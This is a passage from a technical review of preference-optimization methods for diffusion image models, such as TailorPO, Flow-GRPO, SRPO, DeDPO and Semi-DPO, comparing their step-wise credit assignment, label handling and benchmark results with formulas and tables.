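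They also cite a mathematical bound on the error, from earlier work on restoring damaged images. The bound is weak at early steps because it grows with the average distance between the possible pictures and their mean. It also assumes that the measurement includes random noise, which a reward model's score does not, and it becomes strong only when this noise is large.

### What TailorPO gained

In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 simple animal prompts. They trained a separate model for each scorer, so each column below shows how well a method raised the score it was trained on. DDPO is an earlier reinforcement learning method that gives every step the reward of the finished image.

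| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.65 | 5.79 | 20.20 | 27.51 |
| DDPO | 0.99 | 6.57 | 20.24 | 28.00 |
| D3PO | 0.95 | 6.46 | 20.40 | 27.80 |
| SPO | 0.95 | 5.89 | 20.38 | 27.88 |
| TailorPO | 1.20 | 6.66 | 20.34 | 28.37 |
| TailorPO-G | 1.26 | 6.96 | 20.68 | 28.03 |

TailorPO led clearly on ImageReward and narrowly on the aesthetic score, but scored slightly below both D3PO and SPO on PickScore. Ten users compared 225 pairs of images for each pair of methods and favoured TailorPO's.

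In an experiment that tested the components separately, ranking the candidates at each step by their predicted final images, but still letting them start from different noisy images, gave an aesthetic score of 6.40. This was no better than the 6.46 from D3PO, which copies the final image's label to every step. When the candidates also started from the same noisy image, the score rose to 6.69. These scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little. But the result fits the algebra above: a better label for a noisy image doesn't help much if the difference between the two images arose at earlier steps.

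Results were mixed on scorers that weren't used in training. The TailorPO-G model trained on the aesthetic score also improved on ImageReward, from 0.65 to 1.04. The one trained on HPSv2 scored lower than the untuned model on both the aesthetic score (5.45) and PickScore (20.04). Ren and colleagues also found reward hacking when they trained on simple prompts for too long. With compressibility as the reward, models trained with each of the methods they show, including TailorPO, learned to generate animals on blank backgrounds.

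### RDPO and the claim of bias

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* that TailorPO's estimate is biased. The reward of the predicted final image reflects everything that has happened since generation began, whereas they think the reward for a step should cover only what that step changed. Their method, RDPO, therefore scores each step by the difference between the reward estimates before and after it.

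This is a sensible way to define a step's contribution, but it shouldn't change how RDPO ranks its candidates, because both come from the same noisy image. If the estimate for $x_t$ is 5.0 and the candidates score 5.3 and 5.1, the improvements are 0.3 and 0.1, and the same candidate wins. The loss depends only on which candidate wins, so TailorPO and RDPO should train on identical pairs.

The experiments still showed a gain. With the new estimate alone, the aesthetic score on animal prompts rose to 7.28, compared with 6.96 for TailorPO-G. In another test, without any training, the program generated images by keeping the best of eight candidates at every step. It scored 6.24 with the new estimate and 6.02 with the old one, although both rules should have picked the same candidate every time. The differences must come from something else, such as chance or code that doesn't match the published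 description.

RDPO's other change does alter training. DPO's loss can fall while the probability of the loser rises, provided that the winner's rises faster. Wu and colleagues saw the loser's probability climb steadily when they trained with D3PO on three different rewards. They add a penalty to the margin $m_t$:

$$m_t+\lambda\,\min\left(0,\;\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right)$$

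The extra term is zero as long as the trained model gives the loser no more probability than the reference model does, and negative otherwise. (The published formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward a rising probability, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

The penalty raised the aesthetic score of D3PO from 6.46 to 7.33, of SPO from 5.89 to 6.54, and of TailorPO from 6.66 to 7.51. These gains are larger than TailorPO's gain over D3PO, but the models were again trained on the score being measured. Wu and colleagues also took models trained on animal prompts and tested them on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. TailorPO-G scored 5.32, barely above the untuned model's 5.28, while RDPO reached 5.77. Ren and colleagues had reported a much larger gain for TailorPO-G in a similar test, from 5.69 to 6.45, so it remains uncertain how well TailorPO-G generalizes to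 new prompts.

### GRPO: learning from a group of images

Most work on newer flow-matching models uses online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from images that it generates during training. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from language models. *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* (2025) brought it to image generation at about the same time. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and a reward model scores them. Image $i$ then gets an advantage, which is its score relative to the rest of the group:

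$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

If four images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes every step that led to an image more likely if the image's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. GRPO uses the size of each score and not just the order, but it still gives every step that led to an image the same advantage, based on the finished image.

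Giving every step the final image's score can still work very well. *Flow-GRPO* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 63 to 95 per cent on GenEval when trained with GenEval's own automatic check as the reward. To save time, the model generated its training images in ten steps and used the normal 40 only for the final test. Without the penalty, training on PickScore made the images for a prompt look more and more alike.

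### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO: credit for improvement

Savani and colleagues keep GRPO but replace the copied advantage. Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, finishes every noisy image along the way with a quick run of the ordinary sampler, which adds no fresh noise and takes only five large steps. The reward model scores the result, $r_t$. The credit for a step is the improvement it made:

$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t$$

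The quick run produces one picture instead of a blur of several, so it avoids the half-transparent cats. But that picture is only one of those the noisy image could have become.

Suppose that the estimates along a four-step run are 0.60, 0.75, 0.70, 0.85 and finally 0.90. The improvements are 0.15, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. GRPO would give all four steps the same credit, including the one that made the image worse. Here that step gets the lowest credit. The improvements also add up to the right total, because every estimate except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

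$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t=(r_{T-1}-r_T)+(r_{T-2}-r_{T-1})+\dots+(r_0-r_1)=r_0-r_T$$

In the example, this is $0.90-0.60=0.30$. All runs in a group start from the same noise, so they share the starting estimate $r_T$. The run with the largest total improvement therefore has the best finished image, and the step-by-step credit is consistent with the final reward.

Subtracting the previous estimate matters here in a way it doesn't for RDPO, because Stepwise-Flow-GRPO compares steps from different runs, which start from noisy images of different quality. Without the subtraction, a poor step in a run that was already going well would score higher than a good step in a run that was going badly.

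Savani and colleagues turn improvements into advantages by subtracting the average over all steps and all runs in the group, then dividing by the standard deviation. The larger improvements at early steps therefore still give larger advantages. However, a step that improves the image by less than the average gets a negative advantage, as the last step would in the example, where the average improvement is 0.075. On average this does little harm, because every run loses the same amount at that step. Computing a separate average for each step led to a similar final reward but took longer.

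Savani and colleagues tested whether a step should also get credit for improvements that it makes possible later. They added a share of the later improvements to each step's credit and found no significant benefit. We would expect this result if the estimates were accurate, because a good layout would already raise the estimate at the step that created it.

Image A won despite the cat's merged leg. If the leg looks separate before some step and merged after it, the score will probably fall at that step, so the step gets less credit even though A wins. This works only if the reward model gives merged legs a lower score. The reward is also still a single number, so a step that improves the layout a lot and spoils the leg a little will count as good. ReCAST later tracks several rewards separately.

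### Faster training, but how much better?

The fairest test of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses PickScore for training and GenEval for evaluation. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were as follows:

| Method | GenEval overall | Counting | Position | Colours on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

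Stepwise-Flow-GRPO improves modestly on Flow-GRPO, mostly in counting and position, which depend on the image's layout. In a version of the experiment without classifier-free guidance, the usual technique for making images follow the prompt more strongly, both methods scored 0.60.

The clearer advantage is speed. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed two to three times fewer training rounds to reach a given reward. Generating and scoring the images took 1.8 to 3.8 times as long per round, depending on the reward model, but Savani and colleagues still report that training took 20 to 40 per cent less time overall. The number of large steps in the quick runs may not matter much. According to the main text, three or fewer give noisy estimates and hurt training, but in an experiment in the appendix, two, five and eight worked about equally well.

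Savani and colleagues also trained directly on GenEval's check as the reward. After 400 GPU hours, their method scored 0.87, and they report 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. But *Flow-GRPO* reports 0.95 with the same base model and the same kind of reward, so the comparison doesn't show that assigning credit to steps more accurately leads to a better final model. The 0.72 may reflect a shorter training run.

With a reward based mostly on whether the image contained readable text, Flow-GRPO broke down after about 500 training steps, while the stepwise version kept improving. But *Flow-GRPO* reports successful training on text, with accuracy rising from 59 to 92 per cent, so the breakdown may depend on the settings.

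According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), DenseGRPO also credits improvement. It scores the change in the one-step predicted image, and it reached 0.74 on GenEval, compared with 0.71 for Flow-GRPO. The survey also describes methods that estimate a step's value by branching. TreeGRPO, for instance, finishes several images from the same noisy one and compares their actual rewards. This comes closest to the average that Ren and colleagues started from. The branches also save computation by sharing their early steps, and TreeGRPO trained 2.4 times faster with no loss of quality.

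### SRPO: sending reward gradients to early steps

Some methods skip the comparison of candidates and differentiate the reward model itself, which shows directly how to change an image to raise its score. They usually train only on late steps, because predicted images are too poor at early ones. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* proposes a way around this, as part of a method called SRPO. The program adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a finished image, lets the model remove a small part of the noise, and removes the rest exactly:

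$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\Delta\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\sigma_t-\Delta\sigma_t)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of image and noise in $x_t$, and $\Delta\sigma_t$ is the part of the noise that the model has to predict. The coarse structure of the picture is visible even when $x_t$ is 95 per cent noise. Most of this clarity comes from the known noise, so it doesn't show that the model predicts well. But the reward model can score the picture, and its gradient reaches early steps. SRPO gives late steps less weight to limit reward hacking.

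SRPO also changes the reward to the difference between two scores for the same image, one with a desired word such as "realistic" added to the prompt and one with an unwanted word added. This cancels many of the reward model's general biases.

Human annotators rated realism as excellent in 8.2 per cent of images from FLUX.1-dev, a large flow-matching model, before training and 38.9 per cent after SRPO. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the new reward, since the early-step technique with an ordinary reward reached only 5.9 per cent, lower than the untuned model. Applying a reward to early steps doesn't help much if the reward gives high scores to glossy, artificial pictures. SRPO didn't improve prompt fidelity. The GenEval score was 0.678 before training and 0.665 after.

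### A different goal for each stage

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, go further and give up on using the preference reward at every step. They divide generation into three stages, using the noise level and how quickly the CLIPScore of the predicted final image is changing. Each stage has its own reward:

- At early steps, the model earns a reward for moving away from the starting noise, $\lambda_t\lVert x_t-x_T\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_t$ depends on the noise level.
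- At middle steps, it earns the preference reward of the finished image, plus a bonus for large changes in the predicted image that also improve its match with the prompt.
- At late steps, it pays a penalty for moving away from what the original model would have produced.

The SGPO paper argues that early steps are too chaotic for the final reward to be informative, and that late steps mostly offer chances to exploit the reward model. The method still copies the final reward, but only to the middle steps.

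To test for reward hacking, Yan and colleagues trained several methods on the aesthetic score until each reached about 6.0, then compared them on other measures, including diversity and FID. Higher diversity means that images differ more from one another. Lower FID is better, and the scores probably use the untuned model's images as the reference.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | FID | Diversity (LPIPS) |
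|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.51 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 0.829 | 72.4 | 0.640 |
| SGPO, built on DDPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

At the same aesthetic score, SGPO kept more of the original model's variety and scored higher on ImageReward. However, its low FID is partly due to the late-stage penalty, which keeps the output close to the original model's.

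A further experiment, with PickScore as the reward, tested the stages alone and in combination. The middle-stage reward alone raised the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.73, while the early-stage reward alone raised it only to 5.35. Adding the late-stage penalty to the middle-stage reward improved CLIPScore slightly, from 0.239 to 0.244. But a version without stages, which used the exploration bonus at every step, reached an aesthetic score of 5.67. Much of the improvement in aesthetic score may therefore come from the bonus rather than from dividing the process into stages.

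SGPO's early reward doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model can't learn from it to put the cat on top of the dog. LPO got most of its gain in prompt fidelity from these early steps, using a judge that could score very noisy images. The final reward may be a poor guide to early steps, as Yan and colleagues argue, but LPO's results suggest that there is a better one.

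## Filtered, voted and softened labels: improving the one label per pair

Another group of methods focuses mostly on the preference dimensions rather than the steps. Like Diffusion-DPO, these methods give each pair one label for all steps, but they try to make that label more reliable or to choose better pairs.

### Keeping only pairs without a conflict

The simplest remedy is to discard conflicting pairs. Xu and colleagues do this with their scorer, VisionReward, a vision-language model that answers 61 yes-or-no questions about each image. The questions fall into five dimensions, including prompt fidelity and image quality. The score on a dimension is the weighted sum of its "yes" answers, with weights fitted to human choices.

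A pair enters training only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension. In the example of the cat and the dog, image A has the better layout and image B the cleaner detail, so the filter drops the pair. This stops the model from learning to draw the merged leg, but also from learning A's layout.

The main test used a video model, CogVideoX-5B, with about 5,000 training pairs for each method. When Xu and colleagues chose pairs only by a large lead in total score, 1,456 of the 5,270 pairs were still conflicting. Training on those 5,270 pairs raised the overall score from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.73 to 1.70. With the filter, the overall score rose to 4.57 and the prompt score to 1.77. The score for motion fell in both cases, although no winner in the filtered data scored below its loser on motion. VisionReward was used both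 to choose the pairs and to score the results, so a scoring model not used to choose the pairs might have shown a smaller difference.

Filtering discards more pairs as the number of dimensions grows. If $K$ dimensions were independent and had no ties, one image would win on all of them in a fraction $2^{1-K}$ of pairs, which is 6 per cent with five dimensions and 0.4 per cent with the nine that VisionReward uses for video. Real dimensions are correlated, so more pairs survive, but the strictest filter tried for LPO's judge still kept only a fifth of the pairs and made the judge put too much weight on looks. Semi-DPO later started from a similar filter but had the model relabel the rejected pairs, and MCDPO directly compares discarding these pairs with training on them.

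### Choosing pairs from a Pareto front

If a program can generate as many images as it likes, it doesn't need to build a pair out of A and B at all. The method CaPO, from *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, makes 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and scores them with MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for prompt fidelity and VILA for aesthetics. These scores have different ranges, so CaPO converts each one into an average chance of winning against the other images for the same prompt:

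$$R(x_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the raw score and $N$ is the number of images. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

CaPO then draws winners from the upper Pareto front, the images that no other image beats on every score, and losers from the lower front, the images that beat no other on every score. Suppose, with only two scorers, that the program has A, B and three more images of the cat and the dog:

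| Image | Prompt fidelity | Detail | Average | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 | Upper |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.550 | Upper |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | Upper |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 | Lower |
| E | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.500 | Lower |

A and B are both on the upper front, so the program never compares them. Either can be the winner in a pair with D, and the model can learn from A's layout and B's detail. But CaPO draws the winner and the loser separately, so it can also choose B as the winner over E, even though E matches the prompt much better than B does.

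CaPO's loss limits the damage from such pairs. DPO always rewards a wider margin, whereas CaPO trains the margin towards the difference between the two averages, which is 0.40 for A against D but only 0.05 for B against E.

Using all three scorers, CaPO raised results on GenEval, a held-out measure, from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The Pareto fronts account for only part of CaPO's gains. When CaPO instead paired the images with the highest and lowest total scores, the tuned SDXL still beat the untuned version in 61.2 per cent of comparisons by MPS score, the same rate as with the fronts. By VILA score, using the fronts raised the win rate from 75.0 to 79.2 per cent.

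CaPO also gives more weight to noisier steps, and this matters more. Without the weighting, its win rates fell to 56.5 per cent by MPS and 70.8 per cent by VILA. This fits the results for discounting, which helped when a model trained on its own images and a scorer's labels, but did not help by itself on Pick-a-Pic.

### One scorer, one vote

*BalancedDPO* keeps the Pick-a-Pic images but replaces the human label with a majority vote of four scorers: HPS, CLIPScore, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. Each scorer $k$ contributes $s_k=1$ if it rates the first image at least as high as the second, and $-1$ otherwise. The label is

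$$s=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\Big)$$

Votes avoid a problem with adding scores. Suppose the four scorers rate the cat and the dog as follows, with invented numbers on realistic scales:

| Image | HPS | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 5.26 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 4.6 | 5.39 |

B has the higher sum only because the aesthetic predictor uses larger numbers. A wins the vote three to one. Multiplying a scorer's ratings by ten, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, doesn't change its vote, so the scorers don't need a common scale. But a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. The four scorers also aren't independent, since they all build on CLIP.

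The vote doesn't resolve the conflict either. A wins, so training still reinforces the merged leg at every step, as it did with the human label. The formula would give a two-to-two tie a label of 0, and the pair would have no effect, but according to the accompanying text, the second image wins whenever the first has no majority.

The percentages below show how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its untuned version after training with different labels:

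| Source of the label | HPS | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor alone | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

The raw sum lowers CLIPScore almost as much as the aesthetic predictor alone does, as one would expect if the largest numbers dominate the sum. Voting does best in every comparison, but the evaluation uses the same four scorers that supplied the votes. Some of the runs also look unreliable. A model trained on PickScore's labels alone had a higher PickScore than the untuned model only 43.8 per cent of the time.

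The method also replaces the reference model with the current model every 100 training steps, and much of its success depends on this. With voting but a fixed reference model, the win rate was 63.0 per cent by HPS and 47.1 per cent by PickScore, both lower than for Diffusion-DPO. CLIPScore and the aesthetic score were slightly higher.

### Degrees of preference

A vote of three to one and a vote of four to nothing produce the same label. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace win or lose with a degree of preference. Their method, SmPO, uses PickScore to choose the winner and to estimate the probability $p$ that people would agree:

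$$p=\frac{e^{r'(x^w)}}{e^{r'(x^w)}+e^{r'(x^l)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,(2p-1)\,m_t\big)$$

Here $r'$ is the PickScore divided by the range of scores in the dataset (up to a constant that cancels), $m_t$ is the per-step margin, and $\gamma$ is 10. The loss comes from replacing the winner and loser probabilities in DPO with weighted mixtures of the two.

Suppose PickScores in the dataset span 10 points and A leads B by 0.5. Then $p$ is about 0.51, and SmPO multiplies the margin by 0.25. For a lead of 4 points, $p$ is about 0.60 and the multiplier is 2.0. If the scores are equal, the multiplier is zero and the pair teaches nothing. (The paper describes the loss as approaching zero in this case. It actually stays at $\log 2$, and the gradient goes to zero.)

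Discounting a pair with similar total scores makes sense when the two images are equally good in every way. But A and B may have similar totals because one has a much better layout and the other has much better detail. SmPO then discounts the pair at all steps, including the early ones, where the label is right and informative.

The full method does well. On SDXL, it beat Diffusion-DPO in 86.7 per cent of comparisons by HPSv2.1, though in only 50.5 per cent by CLIPScore. Much of this comes from another change, a variant of InPO's inversion. The median scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate the components:

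| Training method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 25.11 | 0.195 | 5.530 | 35.58 |
| With better noise | 29.01 | 0.778 | 5.786 | 36.73 |
| With better noise and soft labels | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |

Soft labels account for 7 per cent of the total gain in HPSv2.1 and 29 per cent of the gain in CLIPScore. The choice of scorer also affects the results. When Lu and colleagues replaced PickScore with the aesthetic predictor, the aesthetic score rose to 5.96 but CLIPScore fell to 36.16.

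### When people disagree with one another

SmPO's $p$ is a scorer's estimate of how divided people are. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a small direct check, in which 25 people saw a Pick-a-Pic pair for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven the right, which the dataset records as the winner. In another pair, the recorded winner looks plainly worse in both quality and prompt fidelity, so the label is probably a mistake, though one label per pair isn't enough to distinguish a mistake from an unusual taste.

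Zhang and colleagues tested how much such labels matter by reversing a random share of the training labels before training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Training on the original labels raised ImageReward from −0.15 to 0.16. Reversing 20 per cent of them lowered the result to 0.00, a loss of about half the gain.

Their remedy, Adaptive-DPO, relies on the tendency of networks to learn common patterns before exceptions. During training, the program compares the current model with a running average of its earlier versions. It computes two quantities for each pair: $c$, which is high when these models disagree with the label, and $s$, the variance of their margins. The pair's weight in the loss is

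$$W=\frac{1}{1+k\,s\,c}$$

with $k=10$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A second change asks for a wider margin on pairs that look reliable, but it adds little.

Suppose most winners in the dataset have intact limbs, so the models come to favour B despite the label. If their margins for A over B are −0.2 and −0.6, then $c$ is 0.98, $s$ is 0.08, and the pair gets a weight of 0.56. The lower weight weakens training on both the merged leg and the layout. If both margins are −0.4, the models reject the label just as firmly on average, but the variance is zero and the weight returns to 1. Multiplying $s$ by $c$ therefore leaves a label at full weight when the models all reject it by the same margin.

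Despite this, Adaptive-DPO works well in practice. It raised ImageReward to 0.43 on the original data, and to 0.31 even with 30 per cent of the labels reversed. Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary Diffusion-DPO on labels chosen by a vote between four scorers and the human label, and this reached 0.32. That result is better evidence for voting than the BalancedDPO results because the reference model stayed fixed. On SDXL, Adaptive-DPO had a smaller advantage over Diffusion-DPO, scoring 0.95 against 0.87.

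Neither voting nor reweighting represents the seven people who preferred the other picture. Adaptive-DPO suppresses their preference in the same way as a careless click.

### When machine labels lean one way

Random mistakes partly cancel over many pairs, but a machine scorer can repeat the same kind of mistake. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, tends to favour a coherent scene and a consistent style, and gives too little weight to photographic realism. More labels from the same model only reinforce this tendency.

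Their method, DeDPO, uses a small set of human labels to estimate and remove the error. Write $\ell(z)$ for the loss on a pair with label $z$, which is 1 if the first image wins and 0 if the second does. Let $\hat z$ be the machine's label, $n$ the number of pairs, and $n_h$ the number that people have also labelled. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\hat z)+\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)\big]$$

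The first sum is the loss computed with machine labels on every pair. The second measures how much the loss changes when human labels replace machine labels. If researchers choose the human-labelled pairs at random, the average change on those pairs is, in expectation, the same as the average over the whole dataset. The total therefore has the same expected value as the loss computed from human labels alone, however inaccurate the machine labels are.

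Statisticians call such a correction doubly robust because it works if either the machine's labels or the estimated chance that a pair gets a human label is accurate. Here the researchers set that chance themselves, so they know it exactly. The theory also requires the machine's labels to be independent of the training data. The correction helped less when the diffusion model supplied its own labels.

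For a human-labelled pair, the correction amounts to a new label:

$$\hat z+\frac{n}{n_h}\,(z-\hat z)$$

Suppose a person prefers A but Qwen picks B, so $z=1$ and $\hat z=0$. If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the new label is 4. In the actual training runs, people had labelled half of each batch, so the new label was 2. An ordinary label of 1 pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.5 at the start, fading towards zero. A label of 2 pushes with a strength of 1.5 at the start and never less than 1, so DeDPO corrects Qwen's choice by training towards A three times as hard at first. If the pair had only Qwen's label, training would push towards B at every step.

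Pham and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, where Qwen agreed with people 83 per cent of the time:

| Labels used | PickScore, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same mixture, with DeDPO's correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding machine labels without correction had almost no effect, but training on the corrected mix of human and machine labels worked as well as training on four times as many human labels. On pairs from HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, Qwen agreed with people 93 per cent of the time, and the correction made little difference.

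About 20 raters then compared the images without knowing which model made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO over simple mixing in 57.3 per cent of cases on visual quality and 54.1 per cent overall. There was no clear difference on prompt fidelity. They slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels over DeDPO.

### Pairs that differ in one local fault

Another approach is to build the pair so that only one quality can explain the label. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, do this for human bodies. They generate an image of a person, have annotators check that the anatomy is plausible, and then automatically damage one part of the body in the image. They either repaint a region, such as a hand, with instructions to introduce an error, or alter the skeleton that guides the pose and regenerate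 the image.

Eleven annotators checked about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept just over 10,000. They rejected a pair if the winner had bad anatomy, the loser had no obvious error, or the rest of the image had changed too much. The two images in a pair have an SSIM (a similarity measure where 1 means identical) of 0.98 outside the altered region and 0.53 inside it.

For the cat and the dog, one would start from an image with the right layout and a separate leg, then repaint that small area to merge the leg into the dog. The layout is the same in both images, so the label concerns only the leg. At early steps, noise hides the difference and the model learns little from the pair. At late steps, the label now reinforces the separate leg, whereas Diffusion-DPO would have reinforced A's merged leg. SPO gets a similar effect by drawing its candidates from the same noisy image, but it needs a judge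 to decide which candidate is better.

Li and colleagues also change the loss, giving extra weight to errors inside the altered region and training the margin towards a fixed target. Without that target the margin could grow without limit, and very large margins seemed to damage overall image quality. They report fewer anatomical errors on SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, with overall quality maintained. However, the method can only teach the model to avoid faults that someone has thought to create, and these pairs don't cover prompt fidelity or style.

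### Real photographs as winners

Even a correct label means only that the winner is better than the loser, and the winner may still have a defect such as a melted leg. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, show Pick-a-Pic winners with local defects or unnatural colours, and propose using real photographs as winners instead. They take professional photographs, keep the more colourful ones, and use a separate network to find the most eye-catching region of each. Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model then repaints that region, usually badly, and the result becomes the loser.

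Instead of A, the winner would be a photograph of a cat jumping on a dog, with every leg intact. The loser would have the same background but repainted animals. The repainted animals might be worse in both detail and prompt fidelity, so this pair can differ on more dimensions than a pair where only one leg is damaged. But the photograph should be better on all of them, so no dimension should conflict with the label.

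Photographs can look very different from a model's own images, and training on such pairs directly can be unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore first train the model to tell real photographs from its own output, which moves its images closer to the photographs, and then apply Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. With just 512 pairs, they report results comparable to ordinary preference training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They also report further gains when they applied the method to models already trained that way.

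The photographs require no new preference labels, but they bring in the tastes of the photographers and of whoever selected the pictures, and the colour filter adds another preference. They are also little use for prompts such as "a girl who used to be a cat", for which no photograph exists.

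## Semi-DPO: letting the model relabel conflicting pairs step by step

Filtering discards conflicting pairs, while voting and soft labels still give each pair one winner for the whole of generation. To get more out of these pairs, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Semi-DPO in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*. The method trains a first model on pairs whose labels look reliable, then uses that model to choose a winner for every other pair at each denoising step. The winner can change between steps, so image A could win while the layout forms and image B while the model draws the detail.

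The name Semi-DPO refers to semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a small labelled dataset and a larger unlabelled one. People labelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs, but Semi-DPO treats most of those labels as too noisy to use.

### What conflicting pairs do to the updates

Liu and colleagues argue that a single label for several dimensions produces conflicting gradients, and support this with a theorem. Papernotes' *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (2026), a summary of their paper, gives the main formula.

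For a given dimension $k$, such as detail, the overall winner is also better on $k$ in a share $p_a$ of the pairs and worse on $k$ in a share $p_c$. At a given step, one pair moves the network's weights by $f\,\Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the direction that favours the labelled winner over the loser and $f$ is how strongly the loss pushes in that direction.

The theorem compares this update with an "oracle" direction $v_k$, the one that training would take if the label recorded dimension $k$ alone. For a pair whose winner is better on $k$, that is $\Delta\phi$ itself. For a conflicting pair it is $-\Delta\phi$. The inner product of the update and the oracle direction is therefore positive for the first group and negative for the second, and its variance has a floor:

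$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\langle f\,\Delta\phi,\;v_k\rangle\big]\;\ge\;p_a\,p_c\,(u_a+u_c)^2$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_c$ are the average sizes of the inner product in the two groups. The bound follows from the law of total variance. The group averages, $u_a$ and $-u_c$, differ by $u_a+u_c$, and this difference alone contributes the variance on the right-hand side.

If 30 per cent of pairs conflict on detail and each pair's update has size 1, the inner product is +1 for 70 per cent of pairs and −1 for the rest. Its variance is $0.7\times0.3\times2^2=0.84$, but its average is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, so training still moves in the right direction. Averaging over many pairs also removes most of the variance. With 2,048 pairs in each update, as in the original Diffusion-DPO experiments, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.02.

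The variance is also a poor measure of harm. If 70 per cent of pairs conflicted instead of 30, the variance would still be 0.84, but the average update would be −0.4 and the model would learn to draw worse detail. According to Papernotes, the opposing updates make the weights oscillate and settle on a worse solution. That may happen, but the theorem proves only that opposing updates exist.

DPO's weighting points to a more definite cost. Imagine that the two images in each pair differ only in detail, and that the model currently gives the better one a margin of $m$. The 70 per cent of pairs with the right label push the margin up with strength $1-\sigma(m)$, and the other 30 per cent push it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The net push is

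$$0.7\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)-0.3\,\sigma(m)=0.7-\sigma(m)$$

This reaches zero at a margin of about 0.85. Without conflicting pairs, the margin would keep growing. The model in this example learns the right preference for detail, but the preference is weaker than it could be. Relabelling some of the conflicting pairs would raise the limit on the margin.

The oracle direction is crude because it reverses the whole pair. For detail, following it means training towards B at every step, including those that set the layout. The theorem therefore does not justify using different labels at different steps. That part of Semi-DPO is based on the separate observation that layout forms early and detail late.

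### Five scorers choose the reliable labels

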